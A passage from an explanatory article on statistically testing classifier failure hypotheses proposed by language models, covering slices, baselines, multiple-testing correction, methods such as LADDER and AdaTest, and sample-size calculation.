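# Testing failure hypotheses proposed by language models: propose-then-verify loops and their statistics

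## What a failure hypothesis is and how a test loop works

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "umbrella" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Developers usually judge it by its average accuracy on labelled examples, but a good average can hide a group of inputs on which the classifier does badly. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average log loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse, was an acceptable 0.35 over 30,000 people, but 0.56 for the about 400 people with doctorates.

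When people can describe such a group in words, they can state the weakness as a failure hypothesis, a sentence such as "the model does worse on people with doctorates" or "the classifier errs more often on flies photographed on flowers". A language model can write dozens of these in a minute, and most will be plausible, but that is no evidence that they are true. A propose-then-verify loop checks each one on examples from the group it describes.

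The loop took roughly its present form in 2022. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) had a language model propose tests for text models while a person kept the valid ones. Similar loops for image models appeared the same year. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) retrieved photographs that matched a description. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated matching images instead. The statistical part of the loop is older. Chung and colleagues were already treating each suspect group as a hypothesis to test.

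### Slices, baselines and lift

Take an invented example. A company has a classifier for photographs of household objects, and someone suspects that it misses umbrellas more often when the umbrella is closed. The slice is the set of examples that satisfy the condition, here photographs of closed umbrellas. The comparison group is photographs of open ones. The claim is then

P(error | slice) > P(error | comparison group),

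where the bar means "given that the example belongs to". The right-hand side is the baseline failure rate. Lift is the left side minus the right: if the classifier misses 20% of closed umbrellas and 8% of open ones, the lift is 12 percentage points. Both groups contain only umbrellas, because a comparison with mugs would mix up the effect of being closed with the effect of being an umbrella.

Chung and colleagues compare a slice with all the remaining examples, while Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, compare it with the whole class, slice included, which gives a smaller gap. If the slice makes up a share *s* of the class, the gap to the whole class is (1 − *s*) times the gap to the rest. This hardly matters for a slice of 2%, but if 30% of the umbrellas are closed, a gap of 12 points shrinks to 8.4. Johnson and colleagues also require a minimum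 gap, 20 points in their main analysis, before they call a hypothesis correct.

### A few failures do not make a pattern

Suppose the suspicion arose because a developer scrolled through the errors and saw five closed umbrellas labelled "walking stick". Those five errors are very weak evidence, however striking they look. Suppose the test set has 5,000 umbrella photographs, 30% of them showing closed umbrellas, and the classifier misses 8% of umbrellas whether open or closed. It will make 400 errors, about 120 of them on closed umbrellas, so anyone browsing the errors will see plenty of these. The developer can't calculate a failure rate for closed umbrellas without also counting the roughly 1,380 that the classifier got right, which don't appear among the errors.

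A failure case is a single error, whereas a failure pattern is a raised error rate across all inputs that fit a description. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured what happens when a search ignores this difference. They ran several methods in which a language model explores another model and reports patterns on its own judgement, with no statistical test. They then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. They estimated that between about 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The models under study generated text and images (one task asked when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English), so those percentages may not hold for classifiers. The same mistake can happen with any kind of model, because a handful of errors leaves out the successes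 needed to calculate an error rate.

### Clustering the errors first

Many methods for finding weak groups start with the errors and describe the groups afterwards. A slice discovery algorithm turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and then looks for clusters with many errors. A person or a captioning model then looks at a cluster and names it, which produces a hypothesis that often nobody tests.

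Johnson and colleagues tested this by showing 15 computer science students 60 groups of images from an object recognition task. Some groups were made by two clustering algorithms (Domino and PlaneSpot), and others were drawn at random from the errors. The students wrote 180 hypotheses. The researchers could find at least 15 more images matching the description for 136 of these, and only 70 of the 136 (51%) passed the 20-point threshold. How many images in a group matched the student's description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct. They suggest the likely reason is that an algorithm built to return high-error groups selects the images in a category that the model handles badly and leaves out the rest.

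The 51% needs some care because a hypothesis with a true gap of 10 points counts as wrong under that bar, and a failure rate measured on 15 images can easily be off by a dozen points. But Gao and colleagues found something similar with machine-written captions. They collected new images to match the captions that two versions of Domino had given to clusters of images, and a strong image classifier failed on 7% to 9% of them. It failed on 1.3% of photographs retrieved with the class name alone, so the captions did describe somewhat harder images, but it also failed on 11.5% of the ordinary benchmark images from which the clusters came. The 7% to 9% range excludes captions that made no sense or named the wrong object, which were a third of the total in one version and over 60% in the other.

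Clusters can still be a useful source of ideas. In the student study, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's clusters were correct, against 35% of those from random errors. The mistake is to name a cluster and stop there, without testing the hypothesis. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reverse the order in *GH-ESD*, a method for object detectors. They first write hypotheses, partly from a language model's general knowledge and partly from descriptions of the data, and then check whether errors become more frequent as images fit a hypothesis better.

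### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with a proposal. The proposer, a language model with its prompt, receives the list of classes and perhaps some errors. It returns candidate sentences, including the umbrella hypothesis, "The classifier struggles with umbrellas that are not in use."

That sentence is not yet measurable, because an umbrella not in use might be furled, or open and drying on a balcony. The developer rewrites it as "the canopy of the main umbrella is folded against the shaft", so that a stranger could answer yes or no for any photograph. Half-open umbrellas go in neither group. The classifier makes an error when its top label for a photograph is not "umbrella".

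Next, before seeing any results, the developer decides to test 200 photographs in each group, states a rule for declaring a finding, and commits to not stopping early. The order matters because the error rates of statistical methods depend on how people collect and select the data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the example of an analyst who keeps collecting data until the result crosses the threshold. The stated 5% false alarm rate then no longer holds.

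The next step is to gather examples for testing the hypothesis. They can come from labelled data, a search of a large collection, or an image generator, but should not include photographs that helped to suggest the hypothesis. The data used to propose hypotheses are called the exploration set, and the separate data used to test them are called the confirmation set.

Someone must check whether each photograph shows an umbrella and whether that umbrella is closed. The membership judge, a person or a model, does the second check, preferably without seeing the classifier's output. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high error rate in a group may come from bad grouping, for instance when a model wrongly marks a photograph as a match. If blurred photographs tend to be judged "closed", the test will measure the effect of blur on the classifier.

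The classifier misses 40 of the 200 closed umbrellas (20%) and 16 of the 200 open ones (8%). The test measures how easily chance alone could produce such a gap. The null hypothesis is the possibility that the test tries to rule out, here that the lift is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. For these counts it is about 0.0003, so if being closed made no difference, about three such experiments in 10,000 would show a gap at least this large in the same direction.

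People often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, but the calculation starts by assuming that it is. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this and similar errors among students, clinicians and researchers. The p-value also depends on other assumptions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that one of them is that nobody selected the result because its p-value was small.

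A loop usually tests many hypotheses. Suppose the proposer wrote 60, including the umbrella one, and the developer tested them all. Those 60 form the family, the set of hypotheses over which the developer wants to limit errors. The crudest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 60, which gives about 0.0008. The umbrella result is still significant at that threshold.

The last step is to report the result or revise the hypothesis. A useful report gives the exact wording of the condition, the counts, and the size of the lift with its uncertainty, here 12 points with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 to 19. The size should be reported separately from the p-value because a very large sample can give a tiny p-value for a lift too small to matter. Chung and colleagues ask for a difference that is both statistically significant and large enough. If the umbrella test had shown no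 clear lift, the developer might have noticed that most of the errors showed compact umbrellas and rewritten the hypothesis to fit. That would be a new hypothesis, and because it came from these photographs, it would have to be tested on new ones.

### Why sixty tests are not like one

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes four possible outcomes of a single test. If the null hypothesis is true, rejecting it is a false positive and not rejecting it is a true negative. If there is a real lift, rejecting the null hypothesis is a true positive and not rejecting it is a false negative. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Failing to reject the null hypothesis proves nothing about the classifier, so the tester makes no claim.

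Suppose that of the 60 hypotheses, 50 describe slices with no lift at all and 10 describe slices with a real one. The developer tests each at 0.05 with no correction, and the samples are large enough for 80% power. On average the results look like this:

| | No lift (50) | Real lift (10) | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as a finding | 2.5 | 8 | 10.5 |
| Not reported | 47.5 | 2 | 49.5 |

The 2.5 is 5% of 50, and the 8 is 80% of 10. So about 2.5 of every 10.5 findings are false, roughly a quarter of the report, although every single test kept its promise of a 5% false-positive rate. That promise concerns hypotheses with no lift. Someone reading the report wants to know about the findings, and for them the relevant share is

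false share ≈ (1 − π) × α / [(1 − π) × α + π × power],

where π is the share of the proposed hypotheses that are real and α is the threshold. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* names the same ingredients: the prior probability that a claim is true, the power and the significance level. Smaller samples make things worse. At 30% power the developer finds only 3 of the 10 real slices, the 2.5 false ones stay, and nearly half the report is wrong.

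The size of the problem depends heavily on π. Colquhoun (2014) used the same kind of arithmetic in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* to conclude that a researcher who claims a discovery at p = 0.05 will be wrong at least 30% of the time. A published reply, *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, argued that the result depends on how good the hypotheses are. With 80% power, 36% of findings are false if one hypothesis in ten is real, but only about 5% are false if 55 in a hundred are real. Both calculations are correct. But nobody knows π beforehand when a language model proposes failures of an unfamiliar classifier, so a developer who assumes the model proposes good hypotheses is already largely assuming that its findings are true.

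Statisticians limit false positives by controlling one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the family of tests. It rises quickly with the number of tests. Chung and colleagues calculate 34% for just 8 independent tests at 0.05 when no slice has a real lift, and for the 50 empty hypotheses above it is 92%. Keeping this rate low suits settings where one false alarm is expensive, such as a recall, but it reduces power. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. Holding it at 10% means that, on average, up to one finding in ten will be wrong. Controlling the FDR is often the better choice for a list of weaknesses that engineers will look into anyway. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets the threshold from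 the whole list of p-values.

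## Getting candidate hypotheses from a language model

Developers can raise π, the share of proposed hypotheses that are real, by choosing what to give the proposer. They can give it only a description of the task, texts about examples that the classifier got right and wrong, or the results of earlier tests. Giving the proposer more information about the classifier's behaviour tends to produce hypotheses that fit that classifier better, but an example used to form a hypothesis can no longer test it fairly.

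### What to show the proposer

A proposer that sees only the task description must rely on general knowledge of what makes such tasks hard, such as poor light, odd angles or one object hiding another. It will tend to miss the quirks of a particular training set. But in tests of object detectors by Zhang and colleagues, proposals based on the task description alone matched known weak groups much better than proposals based on descriptions of the data (0.62 against 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1). Combining the two did best, at 0.73.

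Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, found the opposite for CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings) so that a photograph and its caption get similar lists. Tong and colleagues searched for sentences with different meanings that CLIP treats as nearly the same, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". Given these pairs, GPT-4 described 14 kinds of failure. Without them, language models named only 2 of the 14, and their descriptions led to new failures 29.3% of the time. The results probably differ because people have written a great deal about what makes object detection hard, but in 2023 had written much less about CLIP's text encoder. The detection benchmark may also have favoured general knowledge, because three computer vision researchers defined its weak groups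 and probably thought of the same familiar difficulties as a language model would.

Generating hypotheses from a task description does not weaken the statistical validity of the tests, since every labelled example remains available for testing. One exception is a famous public benchmark, where the language model may have read published analyses of errors on the test images.

Texts about the classifier's errors can lead the proposer to failures that would be hard to guess from the task alone. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) collects captions of images that a classifier got wrong and extracts the words they share. For ants mistaken for bees, one such word was "flower". The proposer should see correct cases too, since a common feature such as leaves will appear among the errors even if it has nothing to do with them. The proposer also can't find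 what the texts leave out. In experiments by Tong and colleagues, it found failures about numbers from only one of the two text collections, and failures about past and future only from the other. The images behind the texts also become part of the exploration set. The keyword method checks "flower" against the same images it came from, so it doesn't test whether the classifier gets ants on flowers wrong more often in general.

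A proposer that sees earlier test results can use a weak signal in them to narrow down the conditions under which a failure occurs. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) prompts a model to write several hypotheses about a classifier, test them one at a time, and stop once it is confident. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop on a small model that answers questions about images. A larger model wrote questions aimed at known weaknesses, graded the small model's answers, and rewrote a catalogue of weaknesses after each round. The final catalogue included categories that none of the human-written starting entries covered, including refusals and gibberish arithmetic.

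The danger is that such a search keeps returning to the weaknesses it already knows. Hashmi and colleagues limit this by drawing images from each source with probability proportional to

0.35/*S* + 0.65*r*,

where *S* is the number of sources and *r* is the source's failure rate so far. The first term keeps every source in play. But even this rule distorts the failure rate. Imagine ten sources, nine where the model fails 10% of the time and one where it fails 50%. Equal sampling would give an overall failure rate of 14%. Under the formula the weak source supplies about 29% of the images, and the overall rate rises to 21%. Results from a search like this are good leads and poor measurements. Each hypothesis also depends on chance results in earlier rounds, so a loop of this kind has the highest statistical cost and needs fresh data or methods designed for adaptive testing.

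### LADDER: from errors to sentences to hypotheses

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, give the proposer sentences that reflect the difference between a classifier's successes and its errors. One of their examples is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, trained on photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The method handles one class at a time. For waterbirds it works like this:

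1. The classifier represents each image internally as a list of numbers. A linear map, fitted on the training images, translates these lists into CLIP's embedding space, where sentences have positions too.
2. The method averages the translated lists of the waterbirds that the classifier got right, does the same for those it got wrong, and subtracts: Δ = mean(correct) − mean(wrong). Δ points towards whatever the correct cases have and the wrong ones lack.
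3. It scores captions by how closely their embeddings align with Δ and keeps the best 200 (100 for medical images). For waterbirds the top captions describe gulls on docks and ducks in the ocean.
4. GPT-4o reads these sentences, without any images, and returns hypotheses of the form "the classifier is biased toward" some attribute. For each one it also writes five short descriptions of images that have the attribute.
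5. The method averages the embeddings of the five descriptions and measures how similar each image is to the average. Images below a threshold form the slice that lacks the attribute. The slice counts as a weakness if its error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%.

The hypotheses describe what helps the classifier, so a tester has to restate them as claims about when it fails. For example, "biased toward water" becomes "the classifier errs more often on waterbirds that are not near water".

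Ghosh and colleagues tested this method on six datasets, covering birds, the hair colour of celebrities, cats and dogs, chest X-rays, and two collections of mammograms. The bird classifier recognised 97.3% of waterbirds in flight and 68.6% of other waterbirds. On X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, the X-ray classifier was right about 98% of the time when a chest tube was visible and 31% when it was not. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with such a tube, so the classifier had learned to spot the treatment. Retraining each classifier's last layer on data balanced for each hypothesised attribute raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 69.1% to 91.4% for birds and from 45.6% to 82.5% on one of the mammogram sets. All the language-model calls cost about $28 in total.

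The repairs are good evidence that some of the hypotheses were useful, but the evidence about the list as a whole is weaker. For each known weak group, the main measure, Precision@10, takes the discovered slice that matches it best and gives the share of that slice's top ten images that belong to the group. Adding false hypotheses to the list doesn't lower the score. Ghosh and colleagues also built a test dataset with a single planted flaw, a yellow box to the left of a red one in most images of one class. LADDER found the flaw, which a method based on simple tags could hardly have done, but it was one of five hypotheses, and the others included "images with small birds". The Precision@10 results also conflict across papers. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER beat Domino in every experiment, while Zhang and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, measured 0.86 for LADDER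 and 1.00 for Domino on the bird data.

A second problem is that the method decides which images have an attribute by using the classifier's own internal representation, translated into CLIP's space. If the classifier represents an image badly, the image may score low on every attribute and also get the wrong label. The slice "without the attribute" could then fill up with errors whatever the attribute is. The chest-tube results may reflect this. Accuracy was 31% on the slice without tubes, but Ghosh and colleagues elsewhere report 60.3% for the same kind of classifier on patients without tubes. Different data or thresholds could explain part of that gap. A developer who borrows the method should still have an independent judge decide slice membership from the images themselves.

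### AdaTest: growing a tree of tests

AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool for text models, collects individual test cases, from which patterns emerge. Each test pairs an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. AdaTest organizes the tests in a tree of topics, like files in folders.

The tester opens a topic containing a few tests, and the tool puts about seven of them into a prompt. It usually places those that failed or came closest to failing towards the end, where they influence the output most. The language model (GPT-3 in the experiments) writes 25 to 150 similar tests. The tool runs them through the classifier and sorts them by how badly they fail, so the tester reads only the top few. The tester throws out tests whose expectation is wrong, saves the good ones and groups them into subtopics. The saved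 tests go into the next prompt. Over several rounds, the suggestions get closer to failing. One user started from "This is not good", which the classifier gave no chance of being positive, and ended with "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it rated 94% likely to be positive.

Ten people with a background in machine learning tried AdaTest and an older tool, CheckList, in which testers write templates by hand. They had eight minutes per task to find failures in a commercial sentiment classifier or a text-completion model, and found about five times as many per minute with AdaTest. In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a toxicity classifier would flag. They found ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote every statement themselves. They always used AdaTest second, though, and Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate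 that practice could account for a factor of up to 2.5, which still leaves a factor of at least four.

These studies count the failures found but don't measure failure rates. In earlier CheckList tests, the same sentiment classifier had failed only 4% of the cases in a test that included clearly positive sentences, yet participants found many failures in that topic. The CheckList templates may have been too simple, but a 4% failure rate would still produce about six failures in 150 suggestions, and the tool puts those at the top of the screen. Finding many failures in a topic is therefore a reason to write down a failure hypothesis. Testing it requires new sentences from the same topic, chosen without regard to how badly the classifier fails on them.

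### Training a questioner to find failures

AdaTest steers the language model through its prompt, whereas some work from 2026 changes the model itself. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a questioner by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of some reward. The questioner writes questions about a photograph, a fixed target model answers them, and a third model checks both. The reward for a question is

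*R* = *a* × (*m* + *w*) × *V* × (1 − *C*) − *b* × (1 − *V*).

*V* is 1 if the question is valid and *C* is 1 if the answer is correct, so only a valid question with a wrong answer earns a reward. The term *m* is larger when the question differs in meaning from earlier successful questions about the same image, and *w* is larger when its opening words are rare. The weights *a* and *b* are fixed.

The target answered 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrongly, compared with 32.2% before training. When Jain and colleagues removed *m* and *w*, the figure rose to 66.7%, but the questioner relied on a few templates such as "How many...". In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a question writer and lowered a target's accuracy from 86.6% to 65.5% in four rounds. In both cases the target stayed the same and the questions got harder, so the numbers measure the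 questioner's skill. The targets were models that answer questions about images, and neither result carries over directly to a classifier with a fixed list of labels. But there too, a proposer rewarded only for failures would probably produce the same failure many times.

### How many hypotheses, and how specific

A language model can write 500 hypotheses as easily as 20, but the later ones are usually worse. Suppose 30% of the first 20 are real and only 5% of the next 100. With a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, the first 20 give on average 4.8 true findings and 0.7 false ones. The next 100 add 4 true findings and 4.75 false ones. Correcting for the extra tests would remove most of the false findings, but it would also reduce the power to detect the real hypotheses among the first 20.

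Zhang and colleagues compared 102 hypotheses written as sentences with 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model judged 74% of the sentences relevant to a known weak group, against 36% of the combinations, and the sentences also covered more of the known groups (90% against 71%). When Jain and colleagues asked for two questions per image instead of one, the number of skills tested rose from 78 to 126, but asking for four raised it only to 137. A sensible routine is to request hypotheses in batches of about 20, merge the duplicates and stop when a new batch adds little. Repeating the prompt or switching to another language model may add more variety than asking for a longer list. Tong and colleagues, for example, queried each model three times and pooled the answers.

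A hypothesis that is too broad dilutes the effect. Suppose the real problem in the umbrella example is compact umbrellas, which make up a third of the closed ones, and the classifier misses 44% of compact umbrellas but only 8% of other closed ones. It still misses 20% of closed umbrellas overall, a lift of 12 points, but the lift for compact ones is 36 points. If a hypothesis is too narrow, there are too few photographs to test it on. Of 1,500 photographs of closed umbrellas, 500 would show compact ones, and if a tenth of those were taken in the rain and a tenth of the rainy ones show a child, only 5 remain. Zhang and colleagues had to leave "cars occluded severely by trees" undecided for this reason.

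Tong and colleagues prompted the model for failures "specific enough that someone could reliably produce" examples of them, which is a good standard for classifiers too. It also helps to ask for one condition per hypothesis, and for both a broad and a narrow version when the right level of generality is unclear. Both versions then count towards the family of hypotheses.

### Merging paraphrases and rejecting untestable hypotheses

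"Umbrella not in use" and "umbrella with a folded canopy" are nearly the same hypothesis, so testing both wastes a test. If both pass, the report will seem to describe two separate weaknesses.

A quick way to find such pairs is to compare the sentences' embeddings and look at the most similar ones. A person should confirm each merge, because a small word can reverse a sentence's meaning but barely change its embedding. Tong and colleagues found that negation was one of CLIP's failures, and an encoder with that weakness might merge "umbrella is closed" with "umbrella is not closed".

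Wording also misses hypotheses that sound different but cover the same images. To find these, the membership judge applies each hypothesis to a common set of exploration images, and the developer calculates the overlap

J(A, B) = (images in both A and B) / (images in A or B or both).

If one hypothesis covers 300 images, another covers 280 and they share 250, the overlap is 250/330, or 0.76, which is high enough to merge them in most cases. A small slice inside a large one, such as "at night" inside "in poor light", gets a low overlap, so the share of the smaller slice that lies inside the larger one is a useful second measure. The two hypotheses may be worth testing separately, but the report should present them as related.

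Ghosh and colleagues' method produced five hypotheses for the stethoscope class, including a brand name, medical settings and children playing with the stethoscope. For each one, accuracy was between 88% and 95% on images with the attribute and between 51% and 58% on images without it. Children and brand names are unlikely to help a classifier equally, so the five slices probably contain largely the same images.

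When two hypotheses are merged, the merged hypothesis should use the clearer wording. Choosing the wording with the larger lift selects on results, which is acceptable only on exploration data.

Some proposals can't be tested. LADDER's list for waterbirds included "conditions like cloudy or sunny" and "actions like flying or sitting", which cover nearly every photograph of a bird and leave no comparison group. "Images that the classifier finds confusing" defines the slice by the error it is supposed to predict. "Photographs taken by beginners" may be true, but nobody can tell from a picture whether a beginner took it. If an object is so blurred that people disagree about what it is, the correct label is in doubt, so nobody can be sure the classifier made an error. Jain and colleagues automated part of this screening by having a model check that each question was grammatical, self-contained,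 answerable from the image and unambiguous. For a failure hypothesis, a quick trial works well. Two people apply the hypothesis to 20 images, and if they often disagree, someone rewrites it or drops it.

### Why the proposer must not see the confirmation set

Suppose captions mention 200 attributes, none of which affects the classifier. In a given dataset, about 10 of them will reach p < 0.05 by chance. A proposer that reads the errors from this dataset will tend to pick those attributes, because they are more common among the errors. If it proposes the ten most striking ones and the developer tests them on the same data, nearly all will pass. On new data, an average of 0.5 of the ten would pass.

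Correcting for ten tests, with a threshold of 0.005, is not enough because the proposer effectively searched all 200 attributes. With 200 independent null attributes, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.005 is 63%. Correcting for the true number of comparisons is also impossible, because there is no record of how many patterns the language model passed over while reading the data. The simplest remedy is to split the data before the proposer sees any of it.

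Leaks can be less obvious than a caption in a prompt. A developer who mentions that "accuracy on blurred images was only 71%" has leaked a test result, and so has one who keeps rewriting the prompt until the hypotheses do well on the confirmation set. Near-copies can also leak information between sets. The chest X-ray collection that Ghosh and colleagues used holds 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, so the split has to be by patient, because a random split by image would put the same patients in both sets.

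## Fixing the comparison and the number of examples

The hypothesis "the classifier errs more often on closed umbrellas" doesn't specify a comparison group or how much higher the failure rate should be. Anyone who chooses these after seeing the results can usually find a version of the test that the hypothesis passes. Before running the classifier on the confirmation set, the developer should therefore write down the comparison group, the smallest lift that would count as a finding, the statistical test and the number of examples.

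### Which examples to compare with

A developer can compare a slice with the rest of its class, with the whole class, or with all the data. Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022), in *AutoSlicer*, use all the data in a system that searches large tables for weak slices. The choice can reverse a verdict. Suppose the household-object classifier fails on 6% of all photographs, 11.6% of umbrellas and 2% of mugs. Someone proposes two failure hypotheses. One concerns umbrellas with wooden handles, a tenth of the umbrellas, where the failure rate is 12%. The other concerns mugs seen from above, a fifth of the mugs, where it is 6%. The lifts in percentage points are:

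| Comparison group | Umbrellas with wooden handles | Mugs seen from above |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the same class | 0.4 | 5 |
| Whole class | 0.4 | 4 |
| All photographs | 6 | 0 |

If a finding needs a lift of at least 3 points, comparing with all photographs gives the wrong result for both hypotheses. It attributes the general difficulty of umbrellas to wooden handles, and it misses the mug failure because mugs are otherwise easy. For a condition within a class, the better default is to compare with the rest of that class. Comparing with all the data suits a different question, such as which product category needs more training photographs.

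The census example from Chung and colleagues shows the same effect in real data. Their model's log loss was higher for people in professional occupations (0.45) than for men (0.41). But the gap from the comparison group was larger for men (0.28 standard deviations, against 0.18 for professionals), because men were compared with women, whose loss was only 0.22.

In the student study by Johnson and colleagues, 51% of hypotheses were correct when each slice was compared with the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to the class name, but only 37% were correct when the same slices were compared with the whole class. For broccoli, for example, the model recognised 88% of the retrieved images but only 58% of all images, probably because CLIP favours photographs that show the object clearly. A broccoli slice with 65% accuracy would therefore be 23 points worse than the retrieved group but 7 points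 better than the whole class. Johnson and colleagues preferred the retrieved group because they had also used CLIP to find the slices, so both groups would share its bias. Collecting both groups in the same way is a good general rule.

Comparing the slice with the whole class also violates the usual tests' assumption that the two groups are separate, since the slice is part of the class. The solution is to test the slice against the rest of the class, then convert the result into the gap between the slice and the whole class.

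Even a well-chosen comparison doesn't show that the condition causes the errors. Suppose the classifier fails on 24% of dim photographs and 5% of bright ones, whether the umbrella is open or closed. If 70% of the closed umbrellas but only 20% of the open ones are in dim light, the classifier fails on 18.3% of closed umbrellas and 8.8% of open ones. The failure hypothesis is true, but adding photographs of closed umbrellas in good light to the training data would probably not help. A developer who suspects that lighting explains the difference can compare closed and open umbrellas separately in dim and bright photographs.

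### Testing the difference between two failure rates

The umbrella experiment found 40 errors among 200 closed umbrellas and 16 among 200 open ones. The standard test for such counts is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the lift by its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation:

z = (p₁ − p₂ − d₀) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the observed failure rates in the slice and the comparison group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. The term d₀ is the lift under the null hypothesis, in the notation of Minitab's *Methods and formulas for 2 Proportions*. When d₀ is zero, the usual version replaces both rates under the square root with the failure rate of the two groups combined, here 14%, which gives z = 3.46.

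The earlier p-value of about 0.0003 is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test also counts equally large differences in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to about 0.0005. A developer who runs two-sided tests at 0.05 but reports only raised failure rates has a 2.5% chance of a false finding for each hypothesis with no lift.

### Setting a minimum lift

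With d₀ at zero, a large enough sample turns any difference into a finding. If the classifier misses 8.5% of 100,000 closed umbrellas and 8% of 100,000 open ones, the two-sided p-value is about 0.00005, for a lift of half a point. Liu and colleagues test only against zero, although their system lets users exclude small slices. Chung and colleagues also require a minimum effect size, which they define as

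φ = √2 × (loss in slice − loss in comparison group) / √(sum of the two variances).

This measure works for any loss, but it can be confusing for failure rates. A rise from 40% to 50% gives φ = 0.20, while a rise from 1% to 11% gives 0.43, although both add ten errors per hundred photographs. Percentage points are easier to connect to consequences. If a company receives 10,000 photographs of closed umbrellas a month, each point of lift means 100 extra errors. The minimum should be the smallest number of extra errors that someone would act on.

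Setting d₀ to the minimum lift makes the null hypothesis "the lift is at most this large". This is stricter than checking that the observed lift exceeds the minimum, which about half of all samples would show if the true lift were exactly at the minimum. For the umbrella data and a minimum of 5 points, z is 2.05 and the one-sided p-value is 0.02. With a minimum of 10 points, the p-value is 0.28. The data therefore give fair evidence of a lift above 5 points, though not enough to remain significant after correction for 60 tests. They give almost no evidence of a lift above 10 points, even though the observed lift was 12.

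Chung and colleagues' tool has a slider for the minimum effect size. This is useful for exploring data, but for a confirmatory test the developer has to choose the value in advance, because the choice can change the result. Johnson and colleagues compared hypotheses from PlaneSpot's clusters with hypotheses from random errors at seven minimum gaps, from 10 to 40 points, and PlaneSpot was significantly better only at 30 points (p = 0.04). They reported all seven comparisons, but someone who chose the minimum after seeing the results could have reported a clear advantage for PlaneSpot.

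### Small samples and related photographs

The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate when there are few errors. A common rule of thumb is to use it only when each group has at least five expected errors and five expected correct answers. Below that, Fisher's exact test is safer. O'Reilly's *Fisher's Exact Test* recommends it for small counts and extreme proportions.

Suppose the classifier fails on 3 of 8 photographs in a slice and 2 of 40 in the comparison group. The z-test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.006. Fisher's test treats the total of five errors as fixed and calculates the probability that at least three of them would fall among the eight slice photographs by chance, which is 2.7%. At a threshold of 0.01, the difference is significant only under the z-test, but Fisher's test is more trustworthy here.

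Fisher's test is also conservative. With these totals, two errors in the slice would give a one-sided p-value of 0.19 and three would give 0.027, with no possible value in between. A one-sided test at 0.05 therefore has a false-positive rate of only 2.7% and loses some power.

Another popular method, the bootstrap, is a poor choice for small slices. It repeatedly draws new samples from the data, with some examples appearing several times and others not at all, and measures how much the result varies. Liu and colleagues used it with 20 resamples and a minimum slice size of one example. If a slice contains three examples and all three are errors, its failure rate is 100% in every resample that includes any of them, so the estimated uncertainty is zero despite the tiny sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small AI evaluations, mostly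 comparing systems on the same examples, and found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples.

Both the z-test and Fisher's test assume that the examples are independent. Ten photographs of the same umbrella are not independent, because a classifier that misses one will probably miss others. If the correlation between errors on photographs of the same umbrella is 0.5, then 200 photographs of 20 umbrellas, ten of each, carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 36, independent photographs.

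A permutation test can handle this. If each umbrella appears either only open or only closed, the developer randomly reassigns the labels "open" and "closed" among the umbrellas, keeps each umbrella's photographs together, and recalculates the lift. After thousands of such shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + shuffles with a lift at least as large as the real one) / (1 + all shuffles).

If the same umbrella appears both open and closed, the permutation test should shuffle the labels within each umbrella instead. Permutation tests are also useful when a method judges a hypothesis by a statistic that has no standard formula for its p-value.

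### How many examples the test needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of examples per group is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

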